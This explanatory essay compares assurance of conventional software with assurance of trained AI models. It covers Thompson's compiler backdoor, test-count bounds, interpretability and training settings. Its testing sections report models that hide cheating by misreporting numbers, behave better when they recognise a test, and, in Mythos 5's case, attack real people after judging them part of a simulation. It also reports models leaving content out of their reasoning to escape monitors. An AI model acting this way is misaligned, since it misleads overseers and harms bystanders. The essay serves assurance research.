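# Why AI systems are harder to assure than conventional software: parameters, training configuration and the integrity of the training environment

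## How conventional software is assured, and what a trained model changes

Assurance is justified confidence that a system does what it should and does nothing harmful. Engineers who build aircraft controls, medical devices or payment systems have to provide it before anyone relies on the product. For ordinary software, they read the source code, test it against written requirements, and check that the installed program was built from that code. Engineers can learn much less from these methods about an artificial intelligence (AI) model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, because its behaviour comes from billions or trillions of numbers that a training process adjusted automatically, rather than from instructions that someone wrote. Those numbers depend on the data, settings and machines used in training.

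*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for the US Department of Defense, defines assurance as "grounds for sufficient confidence" that a system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks, within a defined scope and throughout its life. Engineers set out those grounds in an assurance case, made up of a claim, evidence and an argument. The claim is a statement that could turn out false, for example that a drug pump never delivers more than the dose a nurse has entered. The evidence is what the engineers have gathered, such as test logs, inspection records and proofs. The argument, which is easy to leave out, explains why that evidence, if sound, makes the claim true. Ten thousand passed tests of the pump support the claim only if the tests resemble use on a ward and the pump on the ward runs the program that the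 engineers tested.

### From requirement to running copy

Ordinary software reaches the ward in four stages: a requirement, source code, a built program and a running copy. Each stage has its own kind of evidence.

A requirement is a written statement of what the program must do. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, distinguish verification, which compares the system's behaviour with the specification, from validation, which establishes whether the specification captures what the people concerned want. Engineers keep traceability records that link each requirement to the lines of code that implement it and the tests that exercise it. They can use these records to find requirements that have not been implemented and code that needs an explanation because no requirement calls for it.

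Source code is text that programmers write and other programmers can review. Testers then run it, and coverage tools report which lines and branches the tests reached. Tests can reach every line and still miss a failure. For example, a function that returns 100 / (n − 7) has a single line, which one test with n = 1 covers, but the function fails at n = 7. A formal proof can rule out such failures because it is a mathematical argument, in a form that a computer can check, that some property holds for every input.

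A compiler translates source code into an executable, the file of machine instructions that the computer runs and hardly anyone reads. Reproducible builds, in which the same source always produces a bit-identical executable, let an outsider check this step by rebuilding the program independently and comparing the two files. A difference means that something other than the source got into one of them, such as a timestamp or a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present).

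Publishers use digital signatures to protect the copy of the software that users run. The publisher computes a short fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and signs it with a secret key. The user's machine recomputes the hash and rejects the file if it does not match the signed one. A valid signature is good evidence that nobody altered the file after the publisher signed it, but it does not show that the file was sound when it was signed.

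### A compiler that hides its own backdoor

The step from source code to built program has a weakness that neither review nor a simple rebuild can find. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described it in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), starting from two harmless facts.

A program can print an exact copy of its own source, and the copy can carry any amount of extra text. Programmers can also write a compiler in the language it translates, so that each version builds the next. Suppose such a C compiler does not yet recognise the symbol "\v" for a vertical tab. A programmer writes the character's number, 11, into the compiler's source, builds a new compiler and installs it. The programmer can then replace the 11 with "\v", because the installed compiler already translates "\v" into 11. From then on the number appears nowhere in the source,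 but every new compiler inherits it from the one before.

The attack uses the same inheritance. Thompson added code to the compiler that recognised the source of the Unix login command and compiled it so that it would also accept a password he had chosen. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have spotted this, so he added a second piece of code that recognised the source of the compiler itself and inserted both pieces, using the self-copying trick. He then built this compiler once, installed it, and deleted both pieces from the source. The source no longer contains the added code, but whenever someone rebuilds the compiler from it, the installed compiler puts both pieces back, and every login command it builds accepts the extra password.

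Thompson's moral was "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". He added that he could have used an assembler, a loader or processor microcode instead of a compiler, and that detection gets harder at each lower level. Reproducible builds do not help if everyone uses the same corrupted compiler, because everyone then gets the same corrupted file. An assurance case therefore depends on trust in the build machine and all its tools.

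An answer took until the 2000s. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a short suggestion by Henry Spencer into a working test with a formal proof. In the simplest case, where the suspect compiler was built from its own source, the procedure goes like this:

1. Take an unrelated compiler and use it to build the suspect compiler's source code. The result differs from the suspect file, because two compilers rarely choose the same machine instructions. It should behave the same way, however, since it has the same source.
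2. Use that result to build the same source code again.
3. Compare the second result with the suspect compiler, bit for bit.

If the files match, the suspect executable corresponds to its source. Thompson's attack persists only because each corrupted compiler inserts the malicious code into the next compiler it builds, and using an unrelated compiler interrupts that process. To escape detection, an attacker would have had to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways, and the defender can choose the unrelated one after the attack. The test works only if the unrelated compiler can handle the source and contains nothing hidden that affects this particular comparison. The compiler that the source describes must also be deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input. A match doesn't show that the source is benign, so reviewers still have to read it, which they know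 how to do.

Wheeler ran the test on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small, deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler. Few others have used it. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* lists one public case, in which the developers of the GNU Mes compiler got bit-identical results on three Linux distributions. Wheeler says this gives only limited reassurance, because all three used versions of GCC.

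The threat is well documented. According to Wheeler's page, Thompson deployed the compiler against users of another system. A bug made it one byte longer at every rebuild. The users noticed the growth and, while playing with the compiler, broke the part that copied itself, perhaps without realising what they had. Russ Cox published the annotated code in *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler* (2023). Cruder attacks on build tools have reached the public. In 2015 attackers persuaded developers to use a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's tool for building iPhone apps, and the security company FireEye estimated that it added malicious code to more than 4,000 apps. Attackers also inserted the backdoor in SolarWinds' Orion software during the build, and an independent rebuild would expose that kind of tampering.

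### Proof is getting cheaper for ordinary code

For a long time formal proof was practical only for small, critical programs. The standard example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that its model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026). Nobody needs to read them because, as Kleppmann (2025) had pointed out in *Prediction*, a small checking program rejects every invalid step a language model writes, and the model has to try again.

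The method in *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) starts from each library's existing fuzz harness, a small program that feeds the library random bytes to try to make it crash. The pipeline compiles the library and harness into one executable, with extra checks that turn an invalid memory access into a visible crash. It then generates a theorem that this program ends normally for every input smaller than 64 megabytes. Claude writes the proof. When it finds a real bug, it patches the library and proves the theorem for the patched version. The project covered 239 harnesses and found hundreds of bugs. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, and random testing would be unlikely to find them.

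A user of these proofs still has to trust the theorem, the harness, the mathematical model of the processor and operating system, and the proof checker with the machine it runs on. The compiler that built the library matters much less than in Thompson's case because the theorem is about the machine code it produced, although the crash checks also come from that compiler. The proof checker has Thompson's problem on a smaller scale, because a compiler built it too.

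Lim and colleagues object that the theorems are too narrow. A fuzz harness usually calls the library in one fixed order, so a proof about it covers only that way of using the library. They construct an example in which a library function reads a stream of data in pieces. The harness opens the stream, reads once and closes it, and the proof succeeds. But a program can also legitimately read a 64-byte stream in two pieces of 40 bytes, and the library then copies 16 bytes from beyond the end of the stream. Their remedy is a harness that can issue any legal sequence of calls, which makes the theorem much stronger but harder to prove. They have published such harnesses for 29 libraries as challenges. They argue that the main difficulty is now deciding what to prove, rather than how to prove it. Deciding what to prove is also the first difficulty in assuring a trained model.

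### What training puts in the place of source code

A neural network is a very large arithmetic formula. Numbers go in (software first converts text or images into numbers), and each unit of the network multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products, passes the sum through a simple function and hands the result to the next units. The weights are the main part of the model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training. They usually start out random, and training changes them in small steps:

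new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The gradient measures how steeply the error rises as the weight increases. People choose the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

Suppose a model has a single weight and predicts an output by multiplying its input by that weight. The weight starts at 0.5, and the first training example has input 2 and correct output 3, so the model predicts 1. If the error is measured as the square of the difference, the gradient is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8. With a learning rate of 0.05, the new weight is 0.5 − 0.05 × (−8) = 0.9, and the prediction improves from 1 to 1.8. With a learning rate of 0.3, the weight would be 2.9 and the prediction 5.8, which is further from 3 than before. The order of the examples also affects the final weight. If a second example has input 1 and correct output 1, training on both at a learning rate of 0.05 leaves the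 weight at 0.91 in the order given and 0.93 in the reverse order.

Training a large model applies this rule, or a refinement of it, to billions of weights at once, many thousands of times. The finished file does not record why a given weight is 0.91 and not 0.93.

Developers of language models usually train in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. In fine-tuning, it trains on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and the updates make high-scoring answers more likely. At deployment, developers put the model into service, normally with its parameters fixed. Between stages they save checkpoints, copies of the parameters at one moment. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano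 and Monperrus, 2026) lists other operations that turn one set of parameters into another, such as merging checkpoints, training a model to imitate a different one, and rounding the numbers so that the model needs fewer computing resources to run.

People use the phrase "configuration parameters" for three quite different things here, and an assurance claim has to make clear which it is about.

| Term | What it covers | Where the values come from | Examples |
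|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (weights) | The numbers inside the model | The training process | The 0.91 above, billions of times over |
| Training configuration | Everything people set for a training run | The developers | Learning rate, data mix, rewards, random seeds |
| Serving configuration | The settings under which a finished model runs | Whoever operates the model | Numerical precision, standing instructions (the system prompt), how the software picks each word |

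The items in this table fall into two groups that Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish, symbolic artefacts and trained artefacts. Symbolic artefacts, such as training scripts, prompt templates and server settings files, contain explicit logic, and people can read them, compare versions or regenerate them from source. Trained artefacts, meaning checkpoints and whatever derives from them, hold their behaviour in learned numbers, and inspection alone does not reveal it. Both kinds of configuration are thus mostly readable, but the weights, which hold most of the behaviour, are not.

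Training resembles compiling, with the data and the training configuration as the source code, the checkpoint as the executable, and the training machines in the place of Thompson's compiler. But a programmer who reads source code can work out in advance what the program will do with a given input, whereas someone who reads the training script and a sample of the data can only guess roughly what the model will do. Running the same script again also does not normally produce an identical file, partly because parallel processors may add rounded numbers in a different order. This removes the exact match that reproducible builds check for and the determinism that diverse double-compiling depends on. A signed hash still shows that nobody has changed a checkpoint since its publisher signed it, but, as Cesarano and Monperrus observe, it cannot show that the training procedure in the accompanying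 record produced that checkpoint.

Machine learning also changes how requirements are specified. Kroll and Berzins argue that developers define the specification only indirectly, by choosing a data set and an objective, and they ask, "without an explicit specification, what does one validate or verify against?" Any data set is a finite sample of the situations that can arise in the world, and those situations have no fixed list. Code coverage figures are of little help because many networks put every input through the same arithmetic, so the first test runs nearly every line of code. Testers cannot try every input to a large conventional program either, but they can often infer from one test how the program will handle similar inputs. Kapusta and colleagues warn that in a modern model, a small change to the input may produce chaotic changes in the output.

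Kroll and Berzins see a partial way round this. Engineers can put explicit limits on what a trained component may do, then show that any behaviour within those limits is safe, whatever the model has learned. For a drug pump, the limits might be a few lines of ordinary code that cap the dose. They caution that such a guarantee rests on assumptions that are hard to validate and may change over time. The approach also needs a limit that someone can write down, which is easy for a dose but much harder for a chatbot's advice.

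## What inspecting and testing the parameters can show

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is an open-weight language model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. The file consists of tables of numbers such as 0.0132 and −0.0047. Labels give each table's place in the network, but nothing gives the purpose of any number in it, and this is a greater obstacle to inspection than the file's length. The model has about 35 billion parameters, which fill about 70 gigabytes at two bytes each, a common precision. The largest models have trillions. A person reading one of Qwen's parameters per second without a break would need roughly 1,100 years, but a computer can read the file in minutes.

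Suppose a company requires that its customer-service model never reveal a home address. In an ordinary program, an engineer could trace that requirement to the lines of code that check who is asking. Developers train a model to meet it by adding examples of refusals to the training data. Each update slightly changes a great many weights, including some that the model also uses for grammar and arithmetic. Because no set of weights is dedicated to the requirement, a reviewer can't check the part that implements it or look for weights that no requirement calls for.

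A single test runs nearly all of a network's code, so instead of counting the lines tested, testers might measure the share of neurons (the network's units) that at least one test has switched on. A high share is weak evidence because it shows only that those neurons can respond, while the network's output depends on which neurons respond together and how strongly. Even if each neuron could only be on or off, a network of 300 neurons would have 2^300 combinations, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

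### How much a clean run of tests proves

Testers can still run the model and watch what it does. Suppose that a fault shows in a fraction p of cases, and that a tester runs n independent cases. Each case misses the fault with probability 1 − p, so all of them miss it with probability

(1 − p)^n

A tester who has seen n clean results wants to know how large p could still be. The usual approach is to find the p at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

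p ≈ 3/n

If a system passes all n tests, its failure rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The 95% means that if the true rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty such series of tests would finish without a failure.

For a fault that shows once in a million cases, the numbers are as follows.

| Clean tests | Chance that all of them miss the fault | Highest failure rate they leave open (95% confidence) |
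|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99% | 300 in a million |
| 1,000,000 | 37% | 3 in a million |
| 3,000,000 | 5% | 1 in a million |

Ten thousand tests would almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in a million requests, yet it would occur about a hundred times a day in a service that answers 100 million requests daily.

The bound also requires independent tests, and a thousand rewordings of ten questions provide little more evidence than the ten questions. The tester must also notice the failures. If the grading catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. Testers do miss failures in practice. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes giving Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 tasks that tempted it to cheat. When the grader flagged cheating, peralice at first blamed bugs in the grader, but then found that the model had reported slightly different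 numbers from those in its code, which hid what its solution was doing. Further training resets the count of tests to zero, because any weight may have changed.

Most importantly, the formula applies only if the tests are a random sample of the cases the model will handle in use. Otherwise, n clean tests bound the failure rate only for cases like those tested. An attacker who has found one failing input can easily break this condition by submitting it every time. The US National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) concluded that testing against every possible backdoor trigger is intractable.

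### Equal scores, different behaviour

The condition also fails without an attacker. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained groups of models that differed only in the random seed, which sets chance elements of training such as the starting weights. One group of image classifiers had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test photographs but varied much more on pixelated ones. Models that looked for diabetic eye disease agreed closely on images from familiar cameras and less closely on images from a type of camera absent from the training data.

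They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. They illustrate this with a textbook model of an epidemic, which has two parameters: β, the number of people each infected person infects per day at the start, and D, the number of days an infection lasts. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D. An epidemic with β = 0.5 and D = 5 and another with β = 0.4 and D = 10 both grow at 0.3 per day, so both fit the early case counts equally well. But at the peak, 23% of the population is infected in the first epidemic and 40% in the second. More early case counts would hardly help distinguish them.

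Their networks were small by today's standards, and models that learn from far more varied data probably handle blurry photographs better, but they still encounter conditions that nobody tested. The National Academies mention dirt on a sensor, gradual changes in the landscape in satellite images, and updates to a sensor's software. They add that models cannot robustly detect when an input is unlike their training data, so operators can't rely on a warning from the model. Kroll and Berzins say that performance in use is necessarily lower than laboratory estimates. "Necessarily" seems too strong, since testers can make a test harder than real use, but laboratory estimates are usually too high. Even a perfectly representative set of tests covers only the copy of the model that the testers ran, which may differ from the one that users reach.

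### Models that recognise a test

A language model can also respond to signs that it is being tested. When the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, the model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of episodes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). This is a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

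A model may suspect that it is being tested without changing its behavior, and Anthropic tried to find out how often the suspicion does change it. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state examined each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge then scored how far awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of transcripts from Mythos 5.2 reached the threshold, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three other Claude models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell whether the audit makes the model look safer than it is, or by how much.

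One small experiment suggests how much a model's behaviour could change when it is told it is being tested. In a task that invited a shortcut, peralice added a line telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring its behaviour. The share of runs in which Fable 5.2 took the shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative. It covers one task and one added line, which peralice picked as the most "telling" of the prompt changes from an earlier post and which is much more explicit than the cues in most tests. But if a model did behave this way in general, running a million more cases with the added line would only make the 7% estimate more precise, and testers would still not know that the rate was 34% without it.

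A model can also mistake a real situation for a simulated one. During a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated. Failing a test that the model recognised is therefore still evidence against it, but passing one is weaker evidence in its favour than the 3/n rule suggests.

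Testers can look for such reasoning in the text that models write while working on a problem, but this is becoming less informative. According to 凤凰网, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any steps, could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although this is still hard for them to sustain over tens of thousands of words. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, that some properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than they expected. This makes it more valuable to examine the network itself.

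### What a proof about a network covers

A proof covers every input in a range, including those that nobody has tried. For a neural network, the range is usually a small neighbourhood around one given input. A typical theorem is that the network will still classify a particular photograph of a stop sign as "stop sign" after any changes of up to 1% to the brightness of each pixel. Researchers call this property local robustness.

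The basic method is to pass ranges of numbers through the network instead of single numbers. For example, a tiny network might have two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two neurons. The first neuron computes x₁ − x₂, the second computes x₁ + x₂, and each replaces a negative result with zero. The output is the second neuron's value minus the first's. An engineer might want to prove that the output stays above 0.65 whenever x₁ is between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ is between 0.4 and 0.6.

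1. The first neuron's value must lie between 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7, and the second's between 1.3 and 1.7.
2. The output is therefore at least 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6. That is true but not good enough. The calculation combines the lowest value of one neuron with the highest value of the other, and no single input produces both.
3. The engineer splits the range of x₁ at 1.0 and repeats the calculation for each half. Both halves now give a lower bound of 0.7, which completes the proof.

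In a larger network, the bounds get looser with each layer, so the prover has to split much more often, and each round of splitting can double the number of cases. Modern tools calculate tighter bounds and use better methods for choosing splits, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, which began in 2020, gives an idea of the size of the networks that provers are tested on. Research teams run their provers on a shared set of problems. One standard problem uses networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, which have 300 hidden neurons and about 13,000 parameters each. In 2022 the problems also included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has about 250 times as many parameters as VGG-16. Most of the competition's theorems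 about image classifiers concern small changes to particular pictures.

Engineers can prove something closer to safety when they can write the requirement as a set of inequalities, as they can for ACAS Xu. Its networks take five inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and score five possible advisories. One requirement might be that the network must not advise that the way is clear if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The proof then covers a whole region of situations that matter to a pilot.

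Nobody knows how to write such inequalities for a chatbot. A list of medicines that are dangerous together is useful to both a pharmacist and a poisoner, so whether the answer is harmful depends on facts outside the text. Stability is not a good substitute, because a small change to a sentence, such as adding "not", often should change the answer. Engineers could define a harmful answer as one that a second network labels harmful, and a prover might in principle work with that, but the theorem would then be about the labels, and the engineers would need a separate argument that the labels are right. Anthropic and Theorem's proofs of conventional libraries had a much easier target, since "this program never reads outside its memory" has an exact meaning for every input. AI systems are getting better at writing proofs, but this does not give engineers an exact definition of a harmful answer.

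### Reading the neurons

The other way to learn from the parameters is to work out what the parts of the network do. In a language model, a neuron calculates one number, its activation, from a running list of numbers that the model keeps for each piece of text. It then multiplies a fixed list of numbers by the activation and adds the result to the running list. If each neuron had one job that a person could describe, a reviewer could read a network a little like a program whose functions have sensible names.

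For years most researchers thought inspecting a model's parameters was hopeless. One neuron in an early image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and in a 2023 study of a small language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained a second model to separate the concepts in the first, and studied the second model.

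*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the evidence for neurons mixing concepts has been misread. Cammarata, who helped to find the original examples, now attributes the apparent mixing in the early image model InceptionV1 to faults in its design and to weak tools. With later improvements to the design, and no change to the model's size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer become easy to interpret. Many neurons that appear to mix concepts started with one job and expanded into related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" grew to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

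For Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation) have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how weak an activation the researcher counts and on what counts as one thing. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons, so the unexplained 2% to 4% still amounts to roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles.

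Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to questions about a password-cracking tool and about the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, since the tool is called John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changes to many neurons, most of which represent something related to that fact. These findings are encouraging for efforts to interpret a model's parameters, but they also confirm that, unlike a line of code, a piece of behaviour is rarely located in one place.

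The most detailed measurements come from Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper to Cammarata's essay. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, leaving a small set of neurons always on, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied. Given only the description, a judge model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage. But the comparison text was random and mostly unrelated to the neuron's subject, so this is easier than predicting borderline cases.

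Their sparsity figures concern one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each piece of text, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold because the largest model has so many more neurons. On this measure, a reviewer has more neurons to read in a larger model, even if each one is clear.

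Other researchers doubt that labels for neurons amount to understanding. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of leading models' inner workings. That figure and Cammarata's 90% may be compatible, because labelling individual neurons is not enough to predict a model's behaviour. Researchers would also have to explain how thousands of neurons act together, along with the attention layers, which move information between parts of the text.

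A neuron's description also comes from a sample of text. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second role involving tornadoes. A role that appears in one passage in a million is as hard to find as a fault that appears equally rarely, and the same formula applies. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that interpretability was meant to help people anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. A sample is most likely to lack those situations.

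Readable neurons are most useful when an auditor knows roughly what to look for. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared neurons before and after fine-tuning and found that this helps an auditor discover hidden behaviour. They also examined "unlearning" methods, which developers use to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. Most of those they tested seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and a tester who only asked the model questions could easily miss this. For detecting harmful text, however, the neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

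Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards such narrower uses. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team used to aim mainly at fully understanding how networks work, and now concentrates on catching and explaining bad behaviour in current models. The main reason is urgency, since models' written reasoning now leaves out more of what they work out. Developers will have to make safety decisions before anyone fully understands the networks, though the change isn't an admission that full understanding is impossible.

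### Nobody reads all of a large program either

One could object that trained models are no harder to assure than the software everyone already relies on. Nobody has read all of the roughly 40 million lines of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, or tested every input to it.

This is largely right about testing. The 3/n rule applies to any system. Aviation authorities expect a catastrophic failure to be no more likely than about one in a billion flight hours, and establishing that through failure-free testing alone would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years with one aircraft. Conventional software can also detect when it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and ran the full exhaust controls only during the test. Researchers noticed the discrepancy when they measured emissions on the road, and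 others later found the responsible code in the engine's control unit.

Aircraft engineers have always used other methods alongside testing. They divide a system into parts with narrow connections, so that reviewers can read the few thousand lines on which a safety claim rests and largely ignore unrelated parts, such as the entertainment screens. They write down what each part must do, and for the most critical parts they can sometimes prove that it does so. Plenty of commercial software is built without these methods, and its users have little more assurance than the users of a chatbot, but its developers could apply them if they chose to pay for the work. No equivalent method yet exists for large language models, although research on neurons has made one seem less remote.

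Repairs differ in the same way. An engineer who corrects the dose limit in a drug pump changes a few lines of code and can work out which other parts depend on them. A developer who uses training to remove a dangerous answer from a model changes weights throughout the network and has to test the whole model again. The training may only have taught the model to withhold the answer.

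## How training-time configuration shapes behaviour

Reviewers can read the settings of a training run, unlike the weights, but can't easily predict from them how the finished model will behave. In 2026, three AI companies disclosed incidents in which the software accepted the settings and training ran normally, but the rewards acted on something the developers had not intended.

### From a setting to a weight

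Developers choose the data mix (how much text comes from each source), the filters that remove unwanted examples, the order of the data and of the training stages, the rewards, the learning rate and the random seeds. All of these act through the update rule. The learning rate scales each update, and the other settings determine which gradients training computes, in what order and from which starting weights.

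The single-weight model shows how much the data settings can matter. One of its examples (input 2, correct output 3) fits exactly at a weight of 1.5, and the other (input 1, correct output 1) at a weight of 1. If training uses both equally often, in small steps, the weight settles near 1.4, where the total squared error is lowest. If the second example appears nine times as often as the first, the weight settles near 1.15, and if a filter removes the first, it settles at 1. Training on one example until the weight stops moving, and then on the other, leaves the weight at the value that fits the later example. A large model can keep much of what it learned in earlier stages, but later stages still alter it.

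Random seeds determine the starting weights, the shuffling of the data and the randomness in the answers a model tries out. A different seed alone can change how a model handles unfamiliar inputs, as the eye-disease models showed.

Rewards work less directly, because in reinforcement learning the model's own answers serve as the examples. The reward code scores those answers, so a slight bias in it can compound from one round to the next. Suppose one answer in a thousand contains some verbal habit, and a small preference for it in the reward raises its odds by 5% in every round of training. After 100 rounds the odds are about 130 times as high, and the habit appears in about 12% of answers. Real training is less regular. Researchers have only recently begun to measure such pressures, and Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a mathematical framework for doing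 so. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward for its own sake.

### Configuration as untested code

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google (2015), reports that in a mature machine learning system, the lines of configuration can far outnumber the lines of ordinary code. Any of them can contain a mistake, yet researchers and engineers often treat configuration as an afterthought and may not think it worth testing. In the paper's examples, the system logged one input wrongly for a few days in September, another input does not exist before 7 October, and a third is missing from the live system, so engineers must substitute two others. Someone who picks a date range for the training data needs to know all this, but the program will usually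 run even if they don't.

Sculley and colleagues call their main principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and apply it to learning settings, sampling methods and data selection as well as to inputs. It holds because a model's weights adjust to one another and to whatever the data contains. If one input has always been too high, for example, the model learns to compensate. If the team that supplies the input then corrects it without telling anyone, the model goes on compensating and its predictions get worse. Fixing a bug in ordinary software can also break code that relied on the bug, but compilers and similar tools can list the code that depends on a given part. Sculley and colleagues note that such tools are far less common for data.

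Some changes to training matter much less than others. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compared versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been through pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with the released models, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. The two sets of models scored much the same on tests of cheating, unsafe answers, unnecessary refusals and awareness of being tested. This surprised the researchers, who don't extend the claim to other companies' models. One reader commented that Google's safety-related reinforcement learning may not do very much.

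If the result holds, a reviewer of Gemini's training should start with the fine-tuning examples. But earlier models often write such examples, so any behaviour those models learned from a reward can pass to a new model through the examples.

### A reward that spread goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one such case. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody found this especially alarming.

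The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI noticed that they were concentrated in responses that used "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy came with standing instructions to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. It accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, which made mentions per response about 78 times as frequent as in the rest of ChatGPT.

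The instructions explained part of this. To find the rest of the cause, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, it tended to give higher scores to the answers containing those words.

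OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions as with them. The same weights produce answers in both settings, so a habit rewarded in one can spread to the other. The company then reused some of the model's answers as fine-tuning examples, which strengthened the habit. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also overrepresented, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

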